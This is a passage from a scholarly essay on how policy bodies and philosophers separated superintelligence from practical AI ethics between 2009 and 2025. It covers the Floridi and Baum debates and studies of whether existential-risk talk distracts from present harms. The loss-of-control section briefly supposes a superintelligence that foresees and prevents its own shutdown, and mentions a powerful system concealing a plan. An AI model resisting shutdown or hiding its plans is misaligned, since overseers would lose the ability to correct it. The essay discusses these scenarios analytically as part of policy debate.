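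The association with fiction lasted a long time. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy conversations often treated AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the large companies were pursuing it in earnest (quoted in Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025).

Lack of evidence was a much better reason. In 2009 and 2016 the case for an intelligence explosion consisted almost entirely of arguments like Good's and trends in computer hardware. That is too little to justify a law restricting people's work. But the lack of evidence does not justify ignoring the question, because research is the normal way to deal with missing evidence.

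The 2009 panel followed this principle when it discussed crime. Its members knew of no malicious software that used AI, but they advised starting research on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". They could reasonably treat this threat as more credible than an intelligence explosion, since computer viruses already existed and it was easy to see how learning would improve them. But the panel was more careful about the distant risks than its sceptical verdict suggests, as it also recommended research on verifying how complex systems behave, to reduce unexpected outcomes.

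By 2026, part of this reason no longer held. METR's time horizons and OpenAI's figures for completed research tasks are evidence of how capable machines are and how much they contribute to AI research. Policymakers in 2016 had no comparable evidence. The evidence does not yet settle whether progress will run away. Hagendorff's word "speculative" no longer fits the claim that AI can do a good part of AI research, though it still fits a forecast of the singularity for a particular year.

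### How far off the event was

Nearly everyone who set the subject aside argued that it was far off. They were right about the next few years, since no superintelligence arrived in the decade after the 2009 panel.

The White House committee made a stronger prediction. Its cover letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed the broad intelligence of humans within 20 years, that is, by October 2036. The forecast may still turn out right, but it was overconfident even on the evidence in the report. The committee cited a survey in which half the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040. A respondent who gave exactly 50 per cent, spread evenly over the 24 years to 2040, would put the chance by 2036 at about 42 per cent. One who expected most of the progress to come near the end would give a lower figure, but probably not one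 low enough to count as "very unlikely".

The committee had some reason to distrust the survey. It pointed out that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, when it took 40. But it also noted that recent progress had been faster than experts expected. On one test of image recognition, the best program's error rate had fallen from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, below the human rate of about 5 per cent. Errors in both directions are a reason for wide uncertainty, but the committee treated them mainly as a reason to expect a late arrival.

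President Obama thought there would be plenty of warning. In an interview with the magazine Wired that MIRI quotes, he suggested watching for signs that general intelligence was developing, perhaps over three to five decades, so that "our kids, or our grandkids" could see it coming and deal with it. The White House report included some candidates for such signs, which researchers had offered at its workshops:

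- One system handles a much wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as all the housework that a person can do.
- One method replaces the separate methods that AI used for different problems.
- What a system learns in one task carries over broadly to others.

Large language models now show the last two warning signs to a considerable extent. The same basic method produces translations, computer programs and mathematical proofs, and a model that has learnt from general text needs little or no further training for many new tasks. The housework robot has not arrived, but the other two signs appeared in well under a decade.

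AI100's main reason for thinking general AI was remote has become outdated in the same way. Its experts observed that every application required years of focused research and "careful, unique construction". That was accurate in 2016, but it describes almost none of the ways people now use a general model. Their practical forecasts about daily life were also speculative, despite the near date and familiar objects. They thought self-driving vehicles were likely to make traffic jams and parking problems obsolete by 2030, and expected flying vehicles and personal robots in the typical city. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but these cities still have traffic jams.

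### Whether the same policies would do

The most interesting reason for setting superintelligence aside is the White House committee's claim that its policies would be almost the same whether or not concerns about superintelligence were justified. This could hold even if superintelligence were coming fairly soon, because a belief can be true and important without changing what someone should do today.

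The claim holds for some policies but not others, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose research on controlling AI costs 1 unit and brings benefits worth 2 if fears of superintelligence are groundless and 50 if they are justified. A government should pay for it in both cases, so it need not decide who is right. Now suppose licensing the largest AI training projects costs 10 and brings no benefit in the first case and 500 in the second. This is worth doing only if the chance that the fears are justified is above 2 per cent, so a government considering it has to form an opinion about superintelligence.

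In 2016 most of the proposed policies resembled the research. Bostrom's institute at Oxford sent the White House four "shovel ready" topics, including how to ensure that people can interrupt a learning machine and how to supervise one when feedback is scarce. Ordinary systems already had small versions of these problems. Respondents at X, Google's research laboratory, endorsed a similar list as useful for making better products. Baum (2016) argued that October that people did not have to choose between near and distant threats from AI, because some actions would address both.

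The committee's reason was therefore roughly sound at the time, but it also supports a conclusion the committee did not draw. If the same research serves both purposes, the possibility of superintelligence makes that research more valuable, which is a reason to spend more on it. In the example, the benefit rises from 2 to as much as 50.

Governments later had to consider policies like the licence, such as the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The threshold applies to a model because of the computing power used to train it, whatever customers do with it, and the case for such a rule depends partly on what very capable models might become able to do. The argument that policy would be the same either way no longer works once such measures are under discussion. Governments have to give the distant risk some weight, though they can still disagree about how much, and groups such as AlgorithmWatch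 object that AGI gets outsized attention.

### Consensus and authority

The need for consensus partly explains many of the omissions but does not justify them. The European experts reported that they had not agreed on all their critical concerns, including face recognition, the scoring of citizens by governments and autonomous weapons. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, complained in 2019 that colleagues had weakened the "red lines" he had helped to draft, which set out what Europe should never do with AI.

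Disputed items can return, however. Five years later, the AI Act banned many kinds of social scoring and restricted police use of live face recognition in public places. Legislators could pass these rules by majority vote, and there were existing practices to forbid. In 2019 there was no such practice to forbid for self-improving AGI, so fewer people defended including it when the group needed something to cut.

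Committees on AI had good reason to leave most kinds of human enhancement to the bodies that deal with medicine, since they lacked authority over genes and drugs and some rules already existed. The European experts cited the Oviedo Convention of 1997, a treaty on biology and medicine, as a model for their own approach. The treaty allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and forbids any attempt to alter the genes of descendants. This legally settles much of the dispute between Habermas and Savulescu in the countries that ratified the treaty, which do not include Britain or Germany. Brain implants that run on AI are harder to leave to medical bodies, which may be why UNESCO mentioned them.

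The White House committee advised regulators to start with the existing rules for a product and ask whether they already covered the new risk. This works well for a driverless car, because the Department of Transportation is responsible for cars. But no department was responsible for superintelligence, so an inquiry organised this way was unlikely to reach it. Müller, too, expected in 2020 that much of the eventual policy would cover specific uses of AI rather than the field as a whole.

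The EU has since filled part of the gap. A new AI Office within the Commission supervises the most capable general-purpose models. It can demand information about them and require developers to test them and reduce their risks. However, the AI Act does not apply to military systems and exempts much of the research companies do before putting a product on the market. No body in these documents, including the AI Office, has the authority to decide whether humanity should create minds that surpass its own.

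## How philosophers drew the line with practical AI ethics, 2016 to 2022

Most committees set superintelligence aside because it seemed remote or because their members could not agree about it. Those reasons may not last, and in the same years several philosophers suggested a more durable one, that superintelligence and practical AI ethics are on different levels. Questions on different levels differ in what they are about, what evidence bears on them and who could act on the answers, not only in when they arise. If the two fields differ in this way, an employer with a hiring tool and a government worried about superintelligence would have separate problems even if superintelligence arrived next week. Otherwise, they are working on easier and harder parts of the same problem.

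### Floridi's two churches

The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi, then at Oxford, drew the line most bluntly. Floridi (2016), in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, compared the future of AI to a dark room in an unknown building. People who step inside can panic about monsters, or they can turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture. He thought that two rival "churches" dominated the debate and that both were mistaken. He called one of them the Singularitarians. In a 2015 version of the argument, *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, he gave them three dogmas:

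- Someone will probably create an artificial superintelligence in the foreseeable future.
- Humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it.
- People alive now have a primary responsibility to prevent it or make sure that it is benign.

The other church, the AItheists, holds that computers only manipulate symbols according to rules, so they can't think or know anything. They conclude that there is no real AI and therefore nothing to worry about. Floridi put the American philosopher John Searle among the AItheists.

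Floridi agreed with the AItheists that machines have no intelligence but thought their conclusion was wrong. A dishwasher cleans plates without understanding them, and software can park a car or predict what someone will buy without understanding what it is doing. He called this a separation of agency from intelligence. Machines that understand nothing were already changing people's privacy, work and idea of themselves, and he wanted philosophers to study these changes.

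Floridi's best argument against the Singularitarians concerns the word "could". Someone who already feels unwell has evidence for saying "I could be sick tomorrow", whereas "I could be a butterfly dreaming that it is human" is possible only in the sense that it involves no contradiction. Floridi thought superintelligence was possible only in this second sense. His argument is close to Nordmann's complaint about the disappearing "if", and it is just as sound. But Floridi's conclusion also requires that there is no evidence that superintelligence is more than logically possible.

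He supported that claim by arguing that nobody knew how to begin engineering true AI, partly because people understand so little about their own brains. This was a weak reason, since the companies behind today's models made a lot of progress without that understanding. He also relied on the Turing test, in which judges question a person and a program and try to tell which is which. In 2015 he promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in an annual contest based on the test before July 2018, and none did. Floridi (2022) wrote in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, a longer version of the argument, that no AI had ever passed the test. Three years later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations had picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. Floridi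 had said that passing would not be enough to prove intelligence, so the result does not refute him, but it removed one of his reasons for confidence.

Floridi's separation of agency from intelligence creates a bigger difficulty. If machines can do more and more without being intelligent in his sense, the distinction is no reason to think they will stop short of doing practically everything better than people. A machine that did so would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, even if Floridi still considered it unintelligent.

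Floridi's line therefore separates credible dangers from incredible ones, which is not quite a difference in level. New evidence could move a danger across it. He was clear that the line did not depend on how far off a danger was. In 2022 he criticised experts who answered "not yet" when people asked about a Terminator, because if such a machine were merely a long way off, "we should panic. Immediately." The White House committee of 2016, by contrast, had found the distance reassuring.

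Floridi did not object to abstract questions as such, either. He ended the 2016 essay with a list of goals for AI, such as helping with environmental disasters and always treating people as ends. The 2022 list ends with the goal that AI should make people more human, which no auditor could check in a product. He also charged that talk of superintelligence is irresponsibly distracting, but that is a claim about how people behave.

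### A place of its own

Other writers took superintelligence more seriously but still treated it separately from practical AI ethics. Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher at the University of Vienna, opened his 2020 book *AI Ethics* with superintelligence and transhumanism. He then asked what distinguishes people from machines and whether a machine could matter morally for its own sake. He explained machine learning and data science before turning to present-day problems such as privacy and bias.

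Early debates about AI were as much about people as about machines. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that human knowledge depends on having a body and living in a world, and that programs of the time could not reproduce it. Better software may weaken this view, but someone who holds it can also respond by choosing a new example of what computers can't do. Floridi complained that AItheists did this. By contrast, an employer who learns that a hiring tool rejects qualified women can decide what to do without a theory of human nature.

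Stahl (2021), in *Ethical Issues of AI*, started from the issues that people reported. He drew on the European project SHERPA, which used case studies and a Delphi study, where experts answer several rounds of questions and can revise their views after seeing each other's answers. He discussed three classes of issue. The first arises from machine learning, for instance when a model trained on old records repeats their bias. The second comes from living in a digital world, and much of it would remain if the software were less capable. He called the third "metaphysical" and connected it with AGI.

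"Metaphysical" suggests a difference in kind between asking what something is and asking what to do about it. Sorting issues by type of question gives different results from sorting them by technology. AGI would raise some practical issues, such as who pays people who lose their jobs to it, and a chatbot far short of AGI raises a metaphysical issue when a lonely user asks whether it has feelings.

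The contrast between small and large problems comes from Müller's 2020 survey of the field. Müller wrote that opponents of the superintelligence debate would ask for an ethics of the "small" problems of actual AI and less of the "big ethics" of existential risk. His own view was close to Roache's, that an unlikely event deserves discussion if it would be bad enough. His survey mainly separated questions about AI systems as objects that people make and use from questions about machines as subjects, which might have duties or rights of their own. He put the singularity in the first group, along with privacy and bias.

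Müller gave the opponents one argument that would amount to a difference in level, phrased as a question: "Can we know the ways of the omniscient?" If people can't know anything about how a superintelligence would behave, no evidence could bear on the matter. This argument repeats the strong event-horizon claim and has the same weakness. It also assumes that a superintelligence would be omniscient, which it wouldn't have to be.

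Müller's later entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, suggests a milder contrast. Its current opening lists debates about privacy, automated decisions and employment, and then adds "the more abstract notions of autonomy, agency and superintelligence". Questions can be more abstract and still concern the same subject.

Defenders of superintelligence research also kept the subjects apart. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection that the philosopher Matthew Liao edited in 2020, has 17 essays in four parts. In a review, *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Symons (2025) explains that one part deals with the near future of AI and another with the long-term impact of superintelligence. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a paper that became a chapter of the collection, Bostrom, Dafoe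 and Flynn (2016) argued that superintelligence would create distinctive political conditions, and that these should change which considerations get extra weight in policy. So a difference in level doesn't show which subject matters more, since Floridi used a sharp line to dismiss superintelligence, while Bostrom and his colleagues used its special features to argue for special policies.

### What "level" could mean

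The claim is easier to judge in parts, because the two sets of questions can differ in some respects and be alike in others. The most obvious difference is their subject matter. Practical AI ethics is mostly about how people may treat others when they use AI as a tool, while the questions about superintelligence are about whether a certain kind of mind should exist at all and what place humans would have beside it.

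The two fields also rely on different evidence. Amazon's automated recruitment system discriminated against women, presumably because the company had done so in the past. Müller reports that Amazon abandoned it in early 2017. People could examine that system's decisions, but nobody can examine a superintelligence, so they have to rely on arguments, trends and tests of weaker machines. They also disagree about what those tests show. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas ask whether the failures of present systems are small-scale versions of the difficulty of giving an advanced AI the right values, or whether that extrapolation is unjustified.

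Some philosophers are only partly right to expect clear concepts in practical ethics and obscure ones in talk of superintelligence. Suppose, for example, that a benefits office uses a program to flag suspicious claims in two districts with 1,000 claimants each. The first district has 100 fraudulent claims and the second has 200. In both, the program flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims, and half of the claims it flags are fraudulent. It therefore flags 80 of the 900 honest claimants in the first district (about 9 per cent) and 160 of the 800 in the second (20 per cent). The program treats the districts equally by two measures, but an honest claimant in the second is more than twice as likely to be flagged.

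The office can't settle whether this is fair by collecting more data, because people disagree about what fairness requires. But it can choose a standard, publish its reasons and revise the standard next year. In debates about superintelligence, people dispute the meaning of nearly every important word, including "intelligence", "control" and sometimes "human". Müller objected that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as a single quantity by which every mind can be ranked. That is a little unfair to Bostrom, who described three forms of superintelligence, though nobody has settled how to compare them.

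The two subjects also differ in who could act on an answer. In practical AI ethics, an employer can stop using a program, and a court can order compensation. Legal action may still fail. Müller points out that a person whose privacy a company has violated must identify the responsible legal entity, prove what it did, find a court that accepts the case and get the judgment enforced. There is no obvious court to go to over whether to create a superintelligence, and one country's decision against it may achieve little if others go ahead.

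The date is separate from all of these. In 1965, a discussion of software that rejects job applicants would have been speculative, but its subject would have been the same as it is today. A question can therefore move from the future into the present without changing level.

### The case against a sharp line

Several researchers thought the division did more harm than good. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides presentists and futurists and tried to explain how each came to its position. Presentists usually start with an existing kind of AI and ask how it affects society. Many futurists start by asking what could most affect humanity over the very long term, and come to AI as one candidate, alongside nuclear war and climate change.

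Baum found it ironic that someone who thinks all human lives count equally may pay little attention to racial bias in criminal sentencing, when opposition to that bias rests on the same principle. Such a person may conclude that future people matter most because there could be so many of them. The two groups can therefore share a moral premise but disagree about which lives their actions can affect.

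Baum suggested a different division, between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. Societalists of both kinds could work together on changing the norms of AI researchers, on technical methods that make any AI more beneficial, and on policies that cover all AI. This is sensible advice, but almost everyone will accept in public the principle that AI should benefit society. A government can't use it to decide whether to spend its next million on checking benefits software or on research into controlling a superintelligence, and Baum expected such disagreements to continue as ordinary politics.

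In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, objected to the idea that the two sets of issues are disconnected. They argued that policies and research directions chosen now could strongly affect long-term outcomes. They also thought that people working on immediate problems could learn from the forecasting and contingency planning of those who look further ahead. One technical example is interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, which a post from the Future of Life Institute (2018) describes as a problem that matters both now and later. Interpretability could help a claimant find out why a program flagged her, and help someone testing a much more powerful system find out whether it is concealing a plan.

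These arguments show that the subjects are connected and that people on both sides can cooperate, but not that the questions are of the same kind. A doctor and a road engineer may both campaign for lower speed limits and still have different questions to answer in their work.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, attacked the line itself. They found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" inconsistently, sometimes within a single definition. One guide to AI policy, for example, defined near-term issues as those society was already grappling with, and long-term issues as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. That compares a time with a level of technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four things that the labels combine:

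- Capabilities: whether the issue concerns current AI or much more advanced systems.
- Impacts: whether the effects are immediate or reach far into the future.
- Certainty: how well people understand the issue.
- Extremity: how large the effects might be.

All four are matters of degree, and an issue can score high on one and low on another. For example, existing software might entrench an inequality for generations, so current capabilities would have very long-term impacts. People who sort every issue into two categories can easily miss this one. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* gives another example: frequent changes in AI across many sectors could strain existing treaties. That problem doesn't involve superintelligence, but it is also broader than a question about one product.

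Prunkl and Whittlestone also showed how the two labels can lead people to miss each other's point. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni rejected Bostrom's warnings, citing a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. The underlying disagreement was about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet. The AI researcher Andrew Ng doubted that anyone could, and compared worrying about the problem to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had set foot there.

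This is a convincing case against using "near-term" and "long-term" as names for two separate categories. It is weaker against a difference in level, because their four dimensions cover the date and the evidence but not which concepts are in dispute or who could act on an answer. There could still be a sharp division in one of those.

### Agreement without a shared theory

Stix and Maas asked instead whether the disagreement had to be settled. Charlotte Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group while they wrote, so she worked with people who had failed to agree about self-improving AGI. She and Maas borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law, where people who can't agree on principles still agree on what to do. This approach suits cases where the theoretical dispute looks hard to resolve and a practical decision is urgent. The standard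 example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters did not share a philosophy of where rights come from.

One of their proposals for AI concerned citizens' autonomy. A campaigner against surveillance may support a law limiting systems that secretly shape what people see and believe. Someone worried about the far future may support the same law because such systems could let one generation fix its values permanently. They also suggested cooperation on military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing research that others might misuse.

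Stix and Maas acknowledged that such an agreement may break without warning, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, the parties may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development" without committing to anything.

Their example of publication norms shows where agreement might break down. Both sides may favour caution about releasing a model that helps criminals. But an investigator looking for racial bias often wants companies to open their models to outsiders, while someone who fears the spread of very powerful AI may want them kept closed. When a rule forces that choice, the two sides have to discuss their reasons. The method is most useful when the two sets of questions differ, since people who share a theory would not need it.

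### Loss of control, from a benefits office to a superintelligence

The worry that humans will lose control over decisions appears in both subjects, so it is a good test of whether they differ in level.

Suppose a program at the benefits office gives every claim a risk score, which an official can overrule. An official with 200 claims to review in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, and will usually accept the score, even though the rules require a human to decide. The claimant can't find out how the program reached the score, and, as Müller notes of machine learning in general, even an expert may not know which pattern the program found.

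Suppose that the tax, housing and health departments adopt similar systems, and that the staff who could assess a case by hand retire. Officials could still switch the systems off, but then payments would stop. This could happen without any machine being clever or seizing power. The philosopher Daniel Dennett warned of this in a contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He thought people were about to hand over control to "artificial agents that can't think", and would do so because each step makes sense on its own. Like Floridi, he considered this more pressing than superintelligence.

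At a further stage, a more general system drafts the rules, proposes the budget and advises ministers on whether to replace it. The ministers may be unable to tell good advice from bad. In the most extreme case, a superintelligence could foresee and prevent an attempt to switch it off.

| | Benefits scoring | Government dependent on AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the question is about | whether an official may rely on a score | how much of its work a government may hand over | whether humans should remain the ones who decide |
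| Evidence | past decisions, appeals and audits | trials and the experience of other departments | arguments and tests of weaker systems |
| Concepts in dispute | fairness, genuine review | responsibility, democratic consent | control, human good, the machine's own moral status |
| Who could act | the office, a court or a legislature | a government, at great expense | governments and companies, perhaps only beforehand |
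| When | now | partly now | unknown |

At every stage, people delegate because it saves effort or gives better results, and they may choose the wrong goal. Müller distinguishes the narrow control problem of how humans can stay in control of a superintelligent system from the wider one of how to make sure that an AI system turns out well for people. He illustrates the wider problem with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it told the program only to minimise overpayments, because the program can succeed by refusing honest people.

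### Kind or degree

Most of the differences in the table are differences of degree. The evidence gets thinner gradually, and the later stages would supply some of what is missing now. The date can change without changing anything else. Who could act also changes in small steps, because each department that gives up its trained staff makes it a little harder to go back.

But two things change in kind near the end. One is whether people can correct a mistake. If the benefits office wrongly refuses a thousand claims, it can pay them later and use the errors to improve the program. Practical AI ethics relies on this, because audits, appeals and compensation all come after the harm. Once a system can stop people from changing it, they can no longer learn from a bad decision and try again, so they have to get it right in advance. This change depends on the machine's power to resist, not its scores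 on intelligence tests, so a machine short of superintelligence might cause it too.

The other change is in the reasons for keeping humans in control. The benefits office has two reasons to let an official overrule the program. The official may notice something it missed, such as a bank error, and citizens are entitled to a government that answers to them. Both reasons support human review, so nobody has to decide which matters more. But if a superintelligence judged every case more fairly than any official and would hand back power on request, human review would only add mistakes. If people should still decide, it must be because governing themselves has value even when they do it worse. Political philosophers have long debated that claim, but an office can usually choose software without settling it.

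The two fields do differ in level, but less than Floridi's dark room or the phrase "big ethics" suggests. The difference depends on whether people could still correct the system and on what would justify human control if machines judged better. Practical decisions can lead to these questions gradually, without crossing a clear border. A government could reach them through a series of reasonable purchases and never debate superintelligence. Keeping a few officials who can still assess a claim by hand is a small decision, well within the scope of practical AI ethics, and it may do more to preserve human control than a declaration about machines that don't yet exist.

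## Whether talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 the debate over whether superintelligence belongs with practical AI ethics moved from journals and expert committees to the newspapers. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Floridi had already argued that talk of superintelligence distracts people from what AI is doing now, but his main complaint was that nobody had any evidence for superintelligence. The dispute now centred on the distraction argument, which holds that focusing on superintelligence takes attention or money away from the harms AI already causes.

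### Two public statements and their critics

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including that of Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. The signatories asked whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and called for watermarks on synthetic media, audits, and legal liability for harm. The precedents they listed for a pause were human cloning and changes to the human germline, which Kass and Habermas had opposed two decades earlier.

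In their first footnote, the organisers cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. That paper was about problems with existing language models, which absorb prejudice from their training text, use a lot of energy and write so fluently that readers credit them with understanding.

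Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors objected to the letter calling for an AI pause, which had cited their paper *Stochastic Parrots*. In a statement on 31 March, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that the harms come from people and corporations who deploy automated systems, according to *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a summary by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In a passage reproduced by Axbom (2023), they also linked the letter's organisers to a vision of "radically enhanced posthumans", which raised the charge that transhumanism and AI safety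 share an ideology. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing, but the statement itself did not mention that harm. Fisher and Severini recount that within two weeks António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, was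 urging governments to take the warning seriously.

Bender replied on Twitter that people should worry about what corporations were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The essay *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the executives believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. They kept the data centres running, so they presumably did not think the danger was that close. But expecting a danger in ten years is consistent with wanting to start preparing now.

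In June the editors of the scientific journal Nature told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answered with the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had signed the pause letter, used the space shuttle Challenger as an example. In 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could make its rocket seals fail, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real risk was about one in 100. Price suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit for a danger to the whole species.

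Price's rule is a good answer to the demand that people stop talking about the subject, because Nature's editors could not have been nearly as sure as the rule requires. Like Roache's reply to Nordmann, it doesn't settle how much time or money the subject deserves. Price also considered the objection that, under his rule, a sufficiently terrible imagined disaster would justify almost any precaution. He replied that the probabilities people were giving for AI were far from tiny. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was 5 per cent for outcomes such as human extinction. His reply depends on those estimates, which nobody can check against past cases.

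The two sides sometimes disagreed less than they appeared to. Later in 2023 Gebru signed another statement with former White House advisers. One of the advisers, Alondra Nelson, endorsed the view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention", according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

### Four versions of the argument

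Critics used the word "distraction" for at least four claims, each of which needs different evidence:

- **Public attention.** Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. To test this, researchers have to find out whether people who hear about extinction care less about matters such as bias.
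- **Research money.** Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the worry that unlikely catastrophes draw funds and talent away from harms that fall mostly on marginalised groups. The relevant evidence is in grant records, together with some estimate of what the funders would otherwise have done.
- **Regulation.** Britain's House of Lords warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports. Testing this means looking at how lawmakers spend their time and which bills they drop.
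- **Company interest.** Nature's editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. Here the evidence would be what companies lobbied for and what they gained.

Critics who suspect the companies' motives disagree about what those motives are. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, claimed that some chief executives were spreading fear to obtain strict regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. Nature's editors thought the fear helped companies avoid regulation. Different companies might want different things, but if a critic counts both support for a law and opposition to it as proof of the same motive, the claim cannot be tested.

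Talk of superintelligence could also distract from other future risks. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho complained that fears of malicious superintelligence had overshadowed AI's political and economic risks. Carvalho's concerns were also partly forecasts, about how this round of automation might differ from earlier ones.

### Whether frightening headlines crowd out other worries

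Only the claim about public attention has had a direct experimental test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in tone.

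The headlines did affect people. Reading about existential threats raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If these worries crowded out others, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The changes were:

| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
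| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The only fall, of 0.42 points in May, may have been due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold three or four would be expected to look significant even if the headlines had no effect. When they adjusted for the number of tests, the fall narrowly missed significance. The June result (P = 0.45) implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, which makes a fall as large as May's unlikely. However, the June participants were all American, so British readers might still react differently.

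This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that frightening people about extinction makes them stop caring about bias or misinformation. In June, participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. But a participant can rate both risks highly, whereas a newspaper editor with room for one story has to choose. An experiment that uses a fixed set of headlines will miss any distraction that arises when editors decide what to cover. Reading five headlines is also very different from being exposed to years of coverage.

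### Researchers who work apart

Roytburg and Miller asked whether the people who study the two kinds of risk work together. They used keywords and a language model to search 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and found 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. They defined safety as technical work on keeping AI reliable and under control, some of it with superintelligence in mind, and ethics as work on fairness, accountability and the social effects of existing systems. Of the 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both.

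In 83.1 per cent of collaborations, both authors were safety researchers or both were ethics researchers. Safety researchers worked with their own group 73.5 per cent of the time, and ethics researchers 68.2 per cent. These figures are consistent if, out of every 1,000 collaborations, 469 pair two safety researchers, 362 pair two ethics researchers and 169 pair one of each. If researchers had picked partners at random, about half of collaborations would have been mixed.

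The division is therefore real, but the two fields also overlap considerably. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both fields, and the arithmetic above does not count them separately. Roytburg and Miller also emphasised how few people connect the fields, since the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, however, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of that concentration comes from the way researchers collaborate in general, with a few prolific people working with many others.

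Co-authorship can't show whether safety and ethics researchers compete for funding, because two groups that never work together may depend on the same grants or on entirely different ones. The nearly equal numbers of papers are a mild reason to doubt that safety had pushed ethics out of these conferences. But the balance depends on which conferences one counts, and two of the twelve specialise in the ethical and social side of AI.

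### Where opposing arguments part

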